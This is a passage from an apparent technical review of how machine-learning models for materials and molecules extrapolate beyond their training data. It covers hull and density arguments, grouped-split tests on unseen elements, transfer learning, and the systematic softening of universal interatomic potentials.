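Even if data such as images or molecules vary in only a few independent ways, keeping new cases inside the hull can take exponentially more data as the number of dimensions increases. The team found this with points on a single curve that winds through many dimensions, where the amount of data needed depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. New cases can also fall outside the hull in a trained network's internal representation of the data. In a network trained on ImageNet,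 a large collection of photographs, 90% of test images lay within the hull when the team kept 10 of the representation's 512 dimensions, but 26% did with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

These networks classify most such images correctly, so a position outside the hull does not by itself predict failure. In Carbone's sine wave example, the network failed even at points inside the hull. Checking whether points lie inside the hull is still of some use when there are few inputs. *Nanoscratch-Informed Micro-to-Macro Surrogate Modeling of Fracture Properties in Nano-Silica Modified Portland Cement* used only five inputs, so it could check that all its samples at four intermediate doses of silica lay within the hull of the other samples.

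Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, applied the argument to atomic structures. They took three collections of structures, including one with liquid water for training and 54 phases of ice for testing, and gradually increased the number of dimensions used to describe each atom's surroundings. In two dimensions, every test case lay inside the hull of the training data. With 10 to 20 dimensions, almost none did, even when training and test structures came from the same simulation. The potentials needed those extra dimensions to reach their best accuracy.

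The team found that the density of training points around the test case was a better guide. Errors in the forces were larger where the training data were sparse, although the exact relation varied between materials and models, and the density itself depended on the representation. Density still explains both anomalies, because a test image just outside the hull can have many close neighbours, while the middle of Carbone's gap has none. How close the neighbours need to be depends on how fast the function changes, so a gap of width 2 makes predictions fail for a wave that repeats every 1.57 but is harmless for a straight line.

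### When the inputs change and when the answers change

New cases can differ from the training data in their inputs while the rule that links input to answer stays the same. This is called input shift, or covariate shift. It occurs when a model trained on oxides is used on sulfides and DFT supplies the labels for both. Adding calculations for more sulfides to the training data would fix the problem. The rule itself can also change, as it does between calculated and measured band gaps. A model trained on calculated gaps will be wrong about measured gaps even for crystals in its training set. More calculations would not fix this error, because correcting it requires measurements or knowledge of how calculated and measured gaps differ.

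Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a ceiling on the error that covers both kinds of change. It applies to a classifier h that answers yes or no, such as "stable" or "unstable", with training data from a source domain S and new cases from a target domain T. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

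Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target input distributions differ, counting only differences that classifiers of the chosen type can detect. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

Researchers can estimate the first term from held-out source data. The divergence requires only unlabelled inputs from both domains, and they can approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, much as Carbone suggested doing by eye. But λ includes an error rate on the target, so they cannot measure it without target labels.

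In an extreme case, the source and target domains have identical inputs but opposite labels, so every crystal that is stable in the source is unstable in the target. A classifier with a 5% error rate on the source is then wrong 95% of the time on the target. Its source error and the divergence, which is zero, are the same as they would be if the labels matched. Only λ differs, and it equals 1 because any classifier that is right about a crystal in one domain is wrong about it in the other. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaced λ with a term that is easier to interpret, the distance between the two labelling rules, but calculating that distance also requires labels from both domains.

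In practice λ is often small, and then the bound can be far above the actual error. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that bounds that add a penalty for the shift become useless when the shift is large, even though real models sometimes keep improving. They trained a network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and tested it well outside the training range. As they added data from within the training range, the error outside it kept falling, though more slowly than the error inside.

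The explanation by Adcock and colleagues relies on the function being holomorphic, an extreme form of smoothness. A holomorphic function equals its own power series around every point, so its values in one region determine it elsewhere. Extrapolating from those values is risky for a function of one variable. Extending a polynomial of degree n to twice the training range can magnify small errors by a factor on the order of 3.73ⁿ, which is in the hundreds of thousands for n = 10. They proved that extrapolation can be stable with many variables if the function is progressively smoother in the later ones. The error then falls as a power of the number of examples, even when every new case lies outside the training region. The proof uses polynomials and specially constructed networks rather than the ones people normally train, and it does not apply to a property that jumps at a phase transition.

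### Building in what is already known

Smoothness of this kind is a prior assumption, like the periodic kernel. Other assumptions come from physics, such as symmetries, which can greatly reduce the amount of data a model needs. For example, ten hydrogen atoms in a molecule can be listed in 10! (about 3.6 million) equivalent orders, and a model that ignores the order treats them all as one case.

A model can make accurate predictions for molecules larger than those in its training data if an atom's properties depend mainly on its near surroundings, because a large molecule is then a new combination of familiar parts. *Machine Learning for Quantum Mechanical Properties of Atoms in Molecules* (2015) used this assumption, called locality, to predict properties such as the response of a carbon nucleus to a magnetic field. The model was trained only on the smallest molecules, and its accuracy hardly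 changed with molecule size.

Building physical laws into a model can have the same effect without improving ordinary test scores. *On the equivalence of molecular graph convolution and molecular wave function* (2020) compared a graph network with a model that predicts energy by way of the electron density. The graph network was as good or better on molecules similar in size to those in the training data, but only the physics-based model stayed accurate on larger ones. *Learning the One-Electron Reduced Density Matrix at SCF Convergence Thresholds* reports a similar benefit from learning a quantum-mechanical description of the electrons and computing other properties from it. For water, the gaps between electron energy levels computed this way remained reasonable when a bond was stretched far beyond the training geometries.

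A simple formula is another kind of assumption, and symbolic regression searches for one automatically. *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (2025) notes that a formula found this way extrapolates if it has captured the underlying law, but a good fit does not guarantee that it has. For example, 2.12(1 − cos x) stays within 0.03 of x² for x from 0 to 1, so nobody could tell the two apart by their errors on slightly noisy data from that range. Outside it, the first formula gives 3.0 instead of 4 at x = 2, and 0 instead of 39.5 at x = 2π.

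Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, treat this ambiguity as the central difficulty. Their network has units that compute functions from a list the user chooses, such as squares, sines and logarithms. Training repeatedly removes the least important connections, producing a series of ever shorter equations. They rank these by (N/2) log(MSE) + λW, where N is the number of data points, MSE is the mean squared error, W is the number of remaining connections and λ is here a weight on simplicity. They keep the whole series rather than choose one equation, because the number of connections depends on how the network represents an equation and is only a rough measure of its complexity.

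Assumptions can also reduce accuracy where data are plentiful. *Beyond Stoner-Wohlfarth* (2026) predicted the coercive field of permanent magnets, the reverse field needed to demagnetise them. An analytical law with fitted constants had a root-mean-square error of 195 kiloamperes per metre, compared with 92 for a random forest and 18 for a Gaussian process. All the test cases lay within the sampled range, so the comparison does not show which would do best outside it.

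### Simple models against black boxes

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, tested whether simple models extrapolate as well as complex ones. They used nine datasets, six on materials and molecules and the rest on fish, shellfish and aircraft wings. For each split of the data, a program generated half a million combinations of the inputs by multiplying random powers and logarithms of them, and kept the combination that correlated best with the value to be predicted in a separate validation set. The interpretable model was a straight line fitted to that one combination. They compared it with a random forest and a neural network that used all the original inputs.

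The team measured error as a fraction of the spread of the true answers, so a model that does no better than predicting a constant scores about 1. They compared random splits with splits that held out whole clusters of similar cases.

| Test | Straight line, median error | Black boxes, median error | Share of splits the line won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Held-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

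Muckley and colleagues concluded that people often overstate the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The result is real but modest, because the gap closed mainly through the black boxes getting much worse, and an error of 0.77 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.41. The straight line also had an advantage, since its formula came from the labels of the validation set, which the standard black boxes never saw. In the harder test, that set was a different cluster from the training data. The team deliberately ran the black boxes at default settings because tuning can improve interpolation at the expense of extrapolation, so the study doesn't show how well a carefully designed network would do.

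Results from other tests are mixed. *Limits of Prediction for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery* (von Korff and Sander, 2022) compared six algorithms on 243 datasets, training on low values to predict high ones and the reverse. Linear methods were preferable. However, the algorithms were predicting molecular weight, a calculated measure of oiliness, and the number of carbon-like atoms with a certain bonding pattern. Molecular weight and the atom count are simple sums over atoms, which suits a linear method.

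*Extrapolative prediction of small-data molecular property using quantum mechanics-assisted machine learning* (Shimakawa, Kumada and Sato, 2024) is more informative because it used measured data on 12 molecular properties. Conventional models performed markedly worse outside the range of the training values. According to the University of Tokyo, the best extrapolation came from a simple linear regression whose inputs, taken from quantum-chemical calculations, supplied a good deal of physics. The regression also had extra terms for how those inputs combine.

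A simple model can be clearly less accurate than a more flexible one when predicting beyond its training data. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) trained models on small clusters of sulfuric acid and water and predicted the energies of larger ones. A nearest-neighbour method, which is easy to interpret because it averages the most similar known cases, had a mean error of 1.63 kilocalories per mole, compared with 0.63 for kernel regression, a more flexible method. Some comparisons are inconclusive. In *Assessing data-driven predictions of band gap and electrical conductivity* (2024), a neural network and a random forest did not differ significantly on clusters of data held out from training, because the results varied so much from one cluster to the next.

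People may not have to supply every assumption by hand. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *AI That Masters Predictions Beyond Existing Data* (2025) describes a method that cuts one dataset into many artificial extrapolation tasks and trains a model to do well on all of them. The model predicted accurately for materials with elements and structures absent from its training data and adapted to new kinds of material with few additional examples. But it still assumes that the next shift in the data will resemble the ones its designers could construct from the data they had.

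## Tests of property models on unseen elements and structures

A common test of extrapolation is a grouped split, which holds out materials a chemist would call new, such as every compound of magnesium. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 such tests. The models passed most of them, mainly because the held-out materials were not new in the models' representations. The 2025 journal version, in Communications Materials, also concludes that most such tests measure interpolation.

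### Leaving out elements and symmetries

The team used three databases of DFT calculations: the Materials Project (146,000 entries), JARVIS (76,000) and the Open Quantum Materials Database, or OQMD (about one million). For each test, they removed every material that contained a given element or any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or that had a given crystal symmetry. They then trained a model on the remaining materials and used it to predict the formation energies of the removed ones.

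They compared five types of model. A random forest and boosted trees used 273 designed numerical features per crystal. One neural network started from the electron density. ALIGNN, a graph network, used bonds and the angles between them. LLM-Prop, a language model, used a written description of each crystal.

On the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and the boosted trees for 68%. ALIGNN still scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the team removed the entire fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table. Unseen symmetries were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every space group, the finest symmetry class tested. Symmetry is a poor guide to novelty, because stretching a cubic crystal slightly changes its symmetry class but hardly moves its atoms. Removing all the cubic crystals therefore leaves many near-copies in the training data. When the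 team held out whole families of similar structures, ALIGNN's R² fell below 0.95 only for the Heusler-like structures, where it was 0.86.

A model with an R² of 0.95 still has a root-mean-square error of √0.05, or about 22%, of the spread in the true values. Bartel and colleagues measured a spread of 0.95 eV per atom for formation energies. With that spread, the error would be about 0.21 eV per atom, which is small enough to sort compounds roughly by formation energy but too large to judge their stability.

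### Hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine

The models failed mainly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine. R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. Even so, ALIGNN's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true energies of hydrogen compounds and 0.9 with those of oxygen compounds. A model can have a high correlation and a poor R² if its errors are nearly always in the same direction. If every prediction equals the true value plus a constant b, then R² = 1 − b²/s², where s is the standard deviation of the true values, so a model that overestimates every energy by s ranks the compounds perfectly but has an R² of 0.

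Li and colleagues could not find a property that explained which elements fail. The number of training examples correlated only weakly with R² (rank correlation −0.2). Strong attraction for electrons did not always lead to failure either, since ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on sulfur, chlorine and bromine. To find out whether chemistry or structure caused the errors, the team trained a second model to predict them and measured how much each input contributed to the correction. For hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine, the inputs that describe composition contributed far more than those that describe the arrangement of atoms. The training data had included similar structures, but the relation between chemistry and energy that the models had learned did not hold for these elements.

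### How the input describes an unseen element

As in the search for water-gas shift catalysts, a model can handle an unseen element if the input relates it to elements in the training data. The inputs to ALIGNN and the tree models do this with attributes such as an element's electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table.

One-hot encoding provides no such relation, because it gives each element its own position in a list, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If the training data contain no magnesium, the magnesium position is always 0 in training, so the data never determine the weights attached to it. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) found that describing elements by physical attributes worked better than one-hot encoding on unfamiliar materials, especially with small training sets. Li and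 colleagues suspect a similar problem in LLM-Prop, which treats element symbols as separate pieces of text. LLM-Prop did well on random splits but was the worst model on most left-out elements.

A small model and a small dataset can be enough if the structures are described suitably. The team took about 1,200 structures made only of the six metals from chromium to copper, and left out one metal at a time. Boosted trees scored between 0.87 and 0.93 in these tests, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

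### Two meanings of out-of-distribution

Li and colleagues proposed distinguishing two meanings of "out-of-distribution" that researchers often treat as one. A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if a chosen attribute, such as the elements present, is distributed differently than in the training data. It is representationally out-of-distribution if it lies outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. All 700 tests were statistically out-of-distribution, but few had most of their data outside that region.

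To find that region, the team took the numbers that a trained model computes internally for each crystal, or the designed inputs for the tree models, and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then estimated the density of training data at each test point by adding up bell-shaped curves centred on the training points. A test material counted as inside the region if this density exceeded 0.001.

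| Held-out materials | Database | Model | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | Boosted trees | 93% |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | ALIGNN | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | ALIGNN | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | ALIGNN | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | ALIGNN | 13% |

The division also separated good from bad predictions within a single test. R² was above 0.9 for the oxygen compounds inside the region and close to 0 for those outside. For the few hydrogen compounds inside the region, R² was 0.8.

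The method describes groups better than individual materials. Average error fell as density rose, but some materials in dense regions still had large errors. Reducing the representation to two dimensions discards information, so materials that differ in the full representation can land close together. Similarly, Zeni and colleagues' test structures looked familiar until the team used more dimensions. The percentages in the table also depend on the chosen threshold, and a material can be inside the region for one model and outside it for another.

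### Why more data made hydrogen worse

Li and colleagues found that error fell steadily with more data and training time for test materials inside the training region, as people who train large networks generally expect, but not for materials outside it.

The clearest case was hydrogen in OQMD. When the team increased the number of hydrogen-free training structures from about 10⁴ to 10⁶, ALIGNN's mean error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold. Its error on hydrogen-free test structures kept falling, so the network was still learning. The errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero and fairly narrowly spread with the small training set, but had spread out and shifted towards overestimates with the full set.

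The extra data had strengthened a bias. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training domain and leave its root cause open. In an invented example of how it can happen, the other elements have an attribute x between 0 and 1 and follow the rule y = x², while hydrogen has x = 3 and a true value of 3. A model trained on a few examples may fit only the straight line y = x − 1/6, which predicts about 2.8 for hydrogen. With many examples it can fit the curve, which is more accurate for the other elements but predicts 9 for hydrogen, and training does not penalise that error because the data include no label for hydrogen.

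Longer training had a similar effect. When the team trained boosted trees on JARVIS without fluorine, the error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose continuously, while the error on other compounds kept falling. A scientist who used a random validation set to decide when to stop would therefore have trained the model for too long. The random forest, the simplest model, ranked first or second on hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine, although it had the highest error of the five on a random split of the Materials Project.

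### Compounds of five or more elements

The same analysis applies to a claim about GNoME, Google DeepMind's search for new crystals. Its developers trained models on structures with at most four elements, found that they predicted structures with five or more elements well, and presented this as an emergent ability of deep learning at scale. Critics replied that the result was expected, because the interactions in a complex compound can largely be inferred from simpler compounds. For instance, a five-element compound contains ten pairs of elements, all of which can occur in training compounds with four or fewer elements. Boosted trees could also make these predictions.

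Li and colleagues agree with the critics. In their own version of the test, 92% of the structures with five or more elements were within the region covered by ALIGNN's training data. The error on these structures was lower than on an ordinary test set of simpler compounds. It also fell smoothly as training data increased, whereas an emergent ability is usually defined by a sudden improvement at some scale. Their results show that success on this task is poor evidence of an ability to extrapolate, though they don't measure what GNoME can do because Li and colleagues tested other models.

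### When a database grows

Two years earlier, the same group seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) tested a version of ALIGNN trained on the 2018 release of the Materials Project. Its mean absolute error was 0.022 eV per atom on a random test set from that release, but 0.297 eV per atom, more than 13 times as high, on 5,539 alloys of 34 common metals added to the database by 2021. R² fell to 0.19 on these alloys.

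The alloys that ALIGNN got wrong were highly unstable, with formation energies above 0.5 eV per atom. It underestimated many of these energies by 0.5 to 3.5 eV per atom and predicted negative values for some. In a search for stable compounds, such errors would put highly unstable ones on the shortlist. Boosted trees, whose error on the random test set was more than three times ALIGNN's, did better than ALIGNN on the new alloys, with an error of 0.239 and an R² of 0.58. The random forest did worse than ALIGNN.

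All 34 metals appeared in the training data, and simple counts of training examples did not account for the failures either. ALIGNN predicted 1,045 new alloys of one space group reasonably well, although the training data contained only four alloys with that symmetry. It failed mainly on alloys of three metals in another space group. The range of training energies does not fully explain these failures, because the underestimates began well within that range. A UMAP plot of the designed inputs suggested a shift between the old and new alloys, which the team considered a plausible cause.

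The two studies are consistent if we judge novelty by how much a material differs from the training data, rather than by which elements it contains. Leaving out magnesium compounds still leaves similar compounds in the training data. The 2021 alloys contained only familiar metals, but many combined them in ways that the 2018 data hardly covered. Adding 1% of the new alloys to the training data greatly improved the predictions, provided that the team chose them with the UMAP plot or picked those for which several models' predictions differed.

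### How much training data is redundant

A large database can still leave such gaps if most of its entries resemble one another. *Exploiting redundancy in large materials datasets for efficient machine learning* (2023), also from this group, found that removing up to 95% of the training data had little effect on predictions for materials similar to those in the training data. The redundant entries belonged to over-represented types of material, and keeping them did not prevent the severe loss of accuracy on unfamiliar materials.

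Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data*, found even more redundancy in a different kind of data. Their networks predict the electron density at each point of a fine grid for four systems, namely aluminium, water, an alloy of silicon, germanium and tin, and an alloy of chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel. Łysoń (2026), in *Zabrali modelom AI aż 99% danych. Nie uwierzysz, co stało się później*, reports that the four training sets together held about 174 million grid points. Removing 90% of them barely changed the accuracy. Removing 99% increased the errors, but when the remaining points were well chosen, the errors in energy usually stayed within the range that computational chemists accept.

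Hossain and colleagues found that even removing points at random did little harm, and that choosing points to cover the range of cases allowed much larger cuts. Keeping only the hardest examples worked badly when many points were removed, because it left ordinary cases uncovered. The data could be cut this far partly because each point's description contained 236 to 295 numbers, but the points varied in only about 65 to 90 independent ways. The electron density at a point also depends mostly on nearby atoms, and the same surroundings recur many times.

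These are grid points from four systems, so the result does not mean that 99% of known materials are unnecessary. Removing the points also saved only training time, because the team had already run the DFT calculations that produced them. With 99% of the points removed, the error in the predicted energy of the four-metal alloy with two missing atoms, an arrangement absent from the training data, exceeded the accepted limit.

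### A few examples of the missing element

If coverage matters more than dataset size, a few hydrogen compounds should help more than a million structures without hydrogen. Zhao and Li (2026) tested this in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, using ALIGNN on the Materials Project. They left out platinum, iodine, boron, hydrogen and oxygen in turn. A sixth test, labelled fluorine, also removed chlorine and bromine.

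They first compared seven ways of describing the elements without adding training examples. In five of the six tests, one-hot encoding did worse than giving the network no information about the elements. For oxygen, the mean absolute error was 2.83 eV per atom with one-hot encoding and 0.92 with no element information. Descriptions based on physical attributes did better, but none fixed the poor predictions for hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine. The team then designed a new description from a graph that links similar elements. It improved on ALIGNN's usual description in all six tests, but its error in the fluorine test was about 0.95 eV per atom.

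Adding training examples had a much larger effect. With ALIGNN's usual element description, two structures containing the missing element cut the errors for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%. Ten structures brought all six errors below 0.2 eV per atom. The choice of description also mattered much less by then. For oxygen, the gap between the best and worst of three descriptions shrank from about 2.50 to 0.046 eV per atom.

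The 2024 study had suggested that a simple linear correction might remove the models' systematic bias. Zhao and Li tried one, fitting a slope and an offset to the same ten structures. The correction reduced the hydrogen error from 1.62 to 0.59 eV per atom, whereas retraining the network on those structures reduced it to 0.135. Crystals of the pure element helped much less than compounds, although the team had different numbers of each. Zhao and Li drew the ten structures at random from the same pool as the test materials, so they were probably more representative than the first ten compounds a laboratory would study. An error approaching 0.2 eV per atom is still too large for most judgements about stability.

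### Fixed features with a simple regression

Other remedies start from networks already trained on a large dataset. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, took three graph networks trained on molecules attached to catalyst surfaces and kept their parameters fixed. They trained only a much simpler model, support vector regression, on the networks' internal descriptions of each crystal. For comparison, they retrained all of CGCNN on the same data.

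They tested both methods on 9,024 layered compounds, in which atoms sit between the sheets of a host crystal, and on the alloys added to the Materials Project between 2018 and 2021. The table gives root-mean-square errors in eV per atom.

| Test materials | Fixed features and simple regression | CGCNN, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Layered: random split | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Layered: unseen hosts | 0.099 | 0.120 |
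| Layered: energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| Layered: unseen hosts and extreme energies | 0.199 | 0.308 |
| New alloys: energies within the training range | 0.151 | 0.332 |
| New alloys: energies above the training range | 0.881 | 2.778 |

Over all the new alloys, the fixed-feature method's error was 0.296 eV per atom, compared with 0.537 for the 2022 boosted trees, a large improvement on a test that several models had failed. However, its error on the most unstable alloys was 0.881, which is only accurate enough to identify them as very unstable. The comparison is also imperfect because the 2022 models were trained on the whole 2018 database and the new ones only on its alloys.

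Sugiura and Mizoguchi argue that training a whole network on one property ties its outputs to the range of values in the training data. This is not true of networks in general. Xu and colleagues showed that the outputs of simple networks continue in straight lines beyond their training data. The pretrained features seem to have mattered more than the simple regression, since the same regression with designed inputs had an error of 2.262 on the alloys above the training range, not far below CGCNN's.

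Among the layered compounds, the method had unusually large errors for graphite and for hosts made of yttrium and oxygen. Yttrium was present in the pretraining data but rare among the layered compounds. Lithium was the reverse, and the method handled it well, so relevant examples could make up for gaps in pretraining, but pretraining could not make up for a lack of relevant examples. Carbon was common in both datasets, but graphite was hard because it was the only electrically neutral host, with electrons spread across its sheets in a way that few other crystals share.

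### Keeping the original task during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on new labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, found that it can erase useful distinctions the network had already learned. Their network was pretrained to predict energies and forces for many kinds of molecules and materials, and its internal descriptions separated atoms by element and by number of bonds. After ordinary fine-tuning on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, those groups blurred together. To prevent this, the team trained the network on the new property and on forces at the same time.

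Zhang and colleagues tested multi-task fine-tuning on molecules with extreme values of eight properties. Relative to training from scratch, ordinary fine-tuning cut the error by 17.8% on typical molecules but only 5.6% on extreme ones. Multi-task fine-tuning cut it by 17.3% on typical molecules and 17.1% on extreme ones. These reductions are nearly equal, which Zhang and colleagues describe as closing the generalization gap, but the errors themselves could still differ widely. For the energy gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron levels, the error was still five times as high on extreme molecules as on typical ones. For the dipole moment, multi-task fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch.

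On crystals, multi-task fine-tuning gave the lowest error in 13 of 18 tests. Its worst result was for refractive index in a test on isolated, unusual structures, where its error was 1.25 and the best competitor's was 0.55. One of the 50 test groups caused most of that difference. The second task also has to suit the first. When the team fine-tuned on small molecules with forces in inorganic crystals as the second task, errors on the extreme molecules rose by 20% and were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

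Even when researchers use chemical knowledge to choose a model's inputs, the gains can be uneven. Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, studied layered perovskites, crystals whose inorganic sheets are separated by organic molecules, and held out one family of those molecules at a time. A language model grouped the molecules by features such as size and polarity, and the team kept only the inputs whose relation to the band gap was stable across the groups. The mean error fell from 0.122 to 0.111 eV, but it rose for two of the six families. The baseline blends two models, yet for one family its error was 0.136 eV while the two models' errors were 0.075 and 0.104 eV, which is puzzling because no weighted average of the same predictions could have an error that high. Asking a language model for the band gap directly gave an error of 0.461 eV at best.

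## Learned interatomic potentials outside their training conditions

The models in those tests made one prediction per crystal, and an error on one crystal did not affect the next. A learned interatomic potential makes thousands of predictions in a row during a simulation, and each one affects the atomic positions used for the next. An error can therefore move the atoms into arrangements that the training data do not cover, where further errors are likely to be larger.

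### From DFT forces to moving atoms

Most potentials calculate the total energy by summing one contribution per atom, E = Σ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is a learned function of the elements and positions of the atoms near atom i. The force on atom i is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to its position, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ. Training fits the energies, forces and usually the stresses to DFT values. Forces supply most of the information, since one DFT calculation on a cell of 197 atoms gives a single energy but 591 force components.

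A molecular dynamics program then repeats three steps:

1. The potential computes the force on every atom.
2. The program divides each force by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, and moves the atom accordingly for about one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).
3. The new positions become the potential's next input.

A 20-picosecond simulation takes about 20,000 time steps. If the predicted force on an oxygen atom is wrong by a constant 0.1 eV/Å and nothing opposes the error, the atom is 0.00003 Å out of place after one step and 0.3 Å out of place after a hundred. Usually the neighbouring atoms push it back, and random errors largely cancel, but errors that always point in the same direction do not. A single very large error can also move an atom somewhere it would never have gone.

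*FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found outliers with large force errors in all eleven potentials it tested. UMA predicted the size of the force to within 0.01 eV/Å for 15% of atoms, which was among the better results, but it was wrong by more than 5 eV/Å for 0.65% of atoms, the highest share of the eleven. The test structures were unusually distorted, so errors this large should be rarer in simulations where structures are less distorted.

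Fitting a potential to a single system, as in Carbone's examples, limits this feedback. Atoms in a warm crystal vibrate around the same sites, so snapshots of that crystal at the intended temperature cover most of the arrangements the simulation will reach. A universal potential is not built for one particular material. MPtrj, a common training set taken from the Materials Project's relaxations, has 1.58 million structures of about 146,000 materials, or roughly eleven per material. Users may then simulate heating, compressing or cutting any of these materials.

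### Systematic softening

Because MPtrj comes from relaxations, most of its structures lie close to an energy minimum. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three early universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on structures further from a minimum. The potentials' errors mostly had the same sign.

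| Quantity | Cases tested | Predictions compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Surface energy | 147 surfaces | Nearly all too low |
| Energy of a point defect | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 compounds | Too low for over 90% |
| Barrier to a moving magnesium ion | 470 paths | Mostly too low, with mean errors of 0.30 to 0.49 eV |
| Forces in hot crystals | 1,000 compounds | Too weak for over 90% |

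The team called this systematic softening, because the simulated material behaves as if its bonds were too soft. They measured it by the slope of predicted forces against DFT forces, which is 1 when there is no such bias. For CHGNet on hot Li₂B₃PO₈, the slope was 0.86. Vibration frequencies vary with the square root of stiffness, so if all the restoring forces in a crystal were 0.86 of their true size, its frequencies would be about 7% too low. Ion hopping rates are far more sensitive to errors in the energy barrier, because they are proportional to exp(−Eₐ/kT), where Eₐ is the barrier, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

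A shared bias can be corrected with little data. Deng and colleagues fitted a constant to one high-energy structure of Li₂B₃PO₈ and multiplied CHGNet's energy by it, which scales every force by the same factor. The slope of predicted against reference forces rose to 0.965, and the mean force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. But even a slope of 1 would have left an error of 0.162 eV/Å, so the correction could remove at most about 15% of the error. Retraining the whole network on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, still describes a considerable fraction of the errors as systematic but omits the earlier claim that one data point fixes the problem.

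### Whether broader data removed the softening

Deng and colleagues attributed the softening to a lack of training structures far from equilibrium. OMat24, a dataset of about 118 million structures, includes many of these, made by displacing atoms at random or taking snapshots from high-temperature DFT simulations. In their 2026 review, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues state that OMat24 resolved the softening.

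In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) found support for this only in the larger networks. They trained two designs, NequIP and Allegro, at several sizes and compared their predicted forces on high-energy structures with DFT. The larger training set in the table combines OMat24 with MPtrj and part of the Alexandria database.

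| Potential | Parameters (millions) | Training structures (millions) | Predicted force as a share of DFT force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP, small | 0.6 | 113 | 86.1% |
| NequIP, medium | 3.2 | 113 | 95.0% |
| NequIP, large | 6.8 | 113 | 97.3% |
| NequIP, extra-large | 32.1 | 113 | 97.9% |
| NequIP, large | 6.8 | 1.58 | 96.7% |
| Allegro, large | 12.7 | 113 | 96.9% |
| Allegro, large | 12.7 | 1.58 | 92.8% |

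The smallest network still showed clear softening after training on 113 million structures, while a larger one trained only on MPtrj showed little. More data helped Allegro considerably and NequIP slightly. Kavanagh and colleagues were surprised that network size mattered more than data in this comparison. Softening in small networks is a practical problem because their speed makes them attractive for long simulations.

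An average near 100% can also hide large errors on individual atoms. Amirian and colleagues looked separately at atoms with DFT forces above 1 eV/Å. On displaced structures from OMat24, potentials trained on that dataset had mean errors of 0.10 to 0.20 eV/Å. On MatPES, another dataset with many distorted structures, the same potentials had errors of 0.27 to 0.31 eV/Å, except for UMA, whose outliers raised its error to 1.13 eV/Å. Potentials trained on MatPES had errors of 0.51 to 0.70 eV/Å on the OMat24 structures. Structures far from equilibrium can be distorted in many ways, and training on some kinds of distortion does not guarantee accuracy on others.

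### Crystals under pressure

Pressure pushes atoms closer together than they get in an ordinary relaxation. In *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026) relaxed between 7,473 and 8,173 crystals at each of six pressures, from 25 gigapascals (GPa) to 150 GPa, a pressure found in Earth's outer core. They compared the enthalpies with those from DFT. Enthalpy is H = E + PV, where E is the energy, P the pressure and V the volume.

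At 25 GPa, five published potentials had similar mean errors, from 0.056 to 0.068 eV per atom. At 150 GPa, their mean errors differed by a factor of 13. The table also includes two versions of Tuga-FF, the team's own potential.

| Potential at 150 GPa | Mean enthalpy error (eV per atom) | Median enthalpy error (eV per atom) | Mean volume error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuga-FF, with compressed crystals in training | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.3% |
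| Tuga-FF, without them | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.8% |
| M3GNet | 0.381 | 0.261 | 5.0% |
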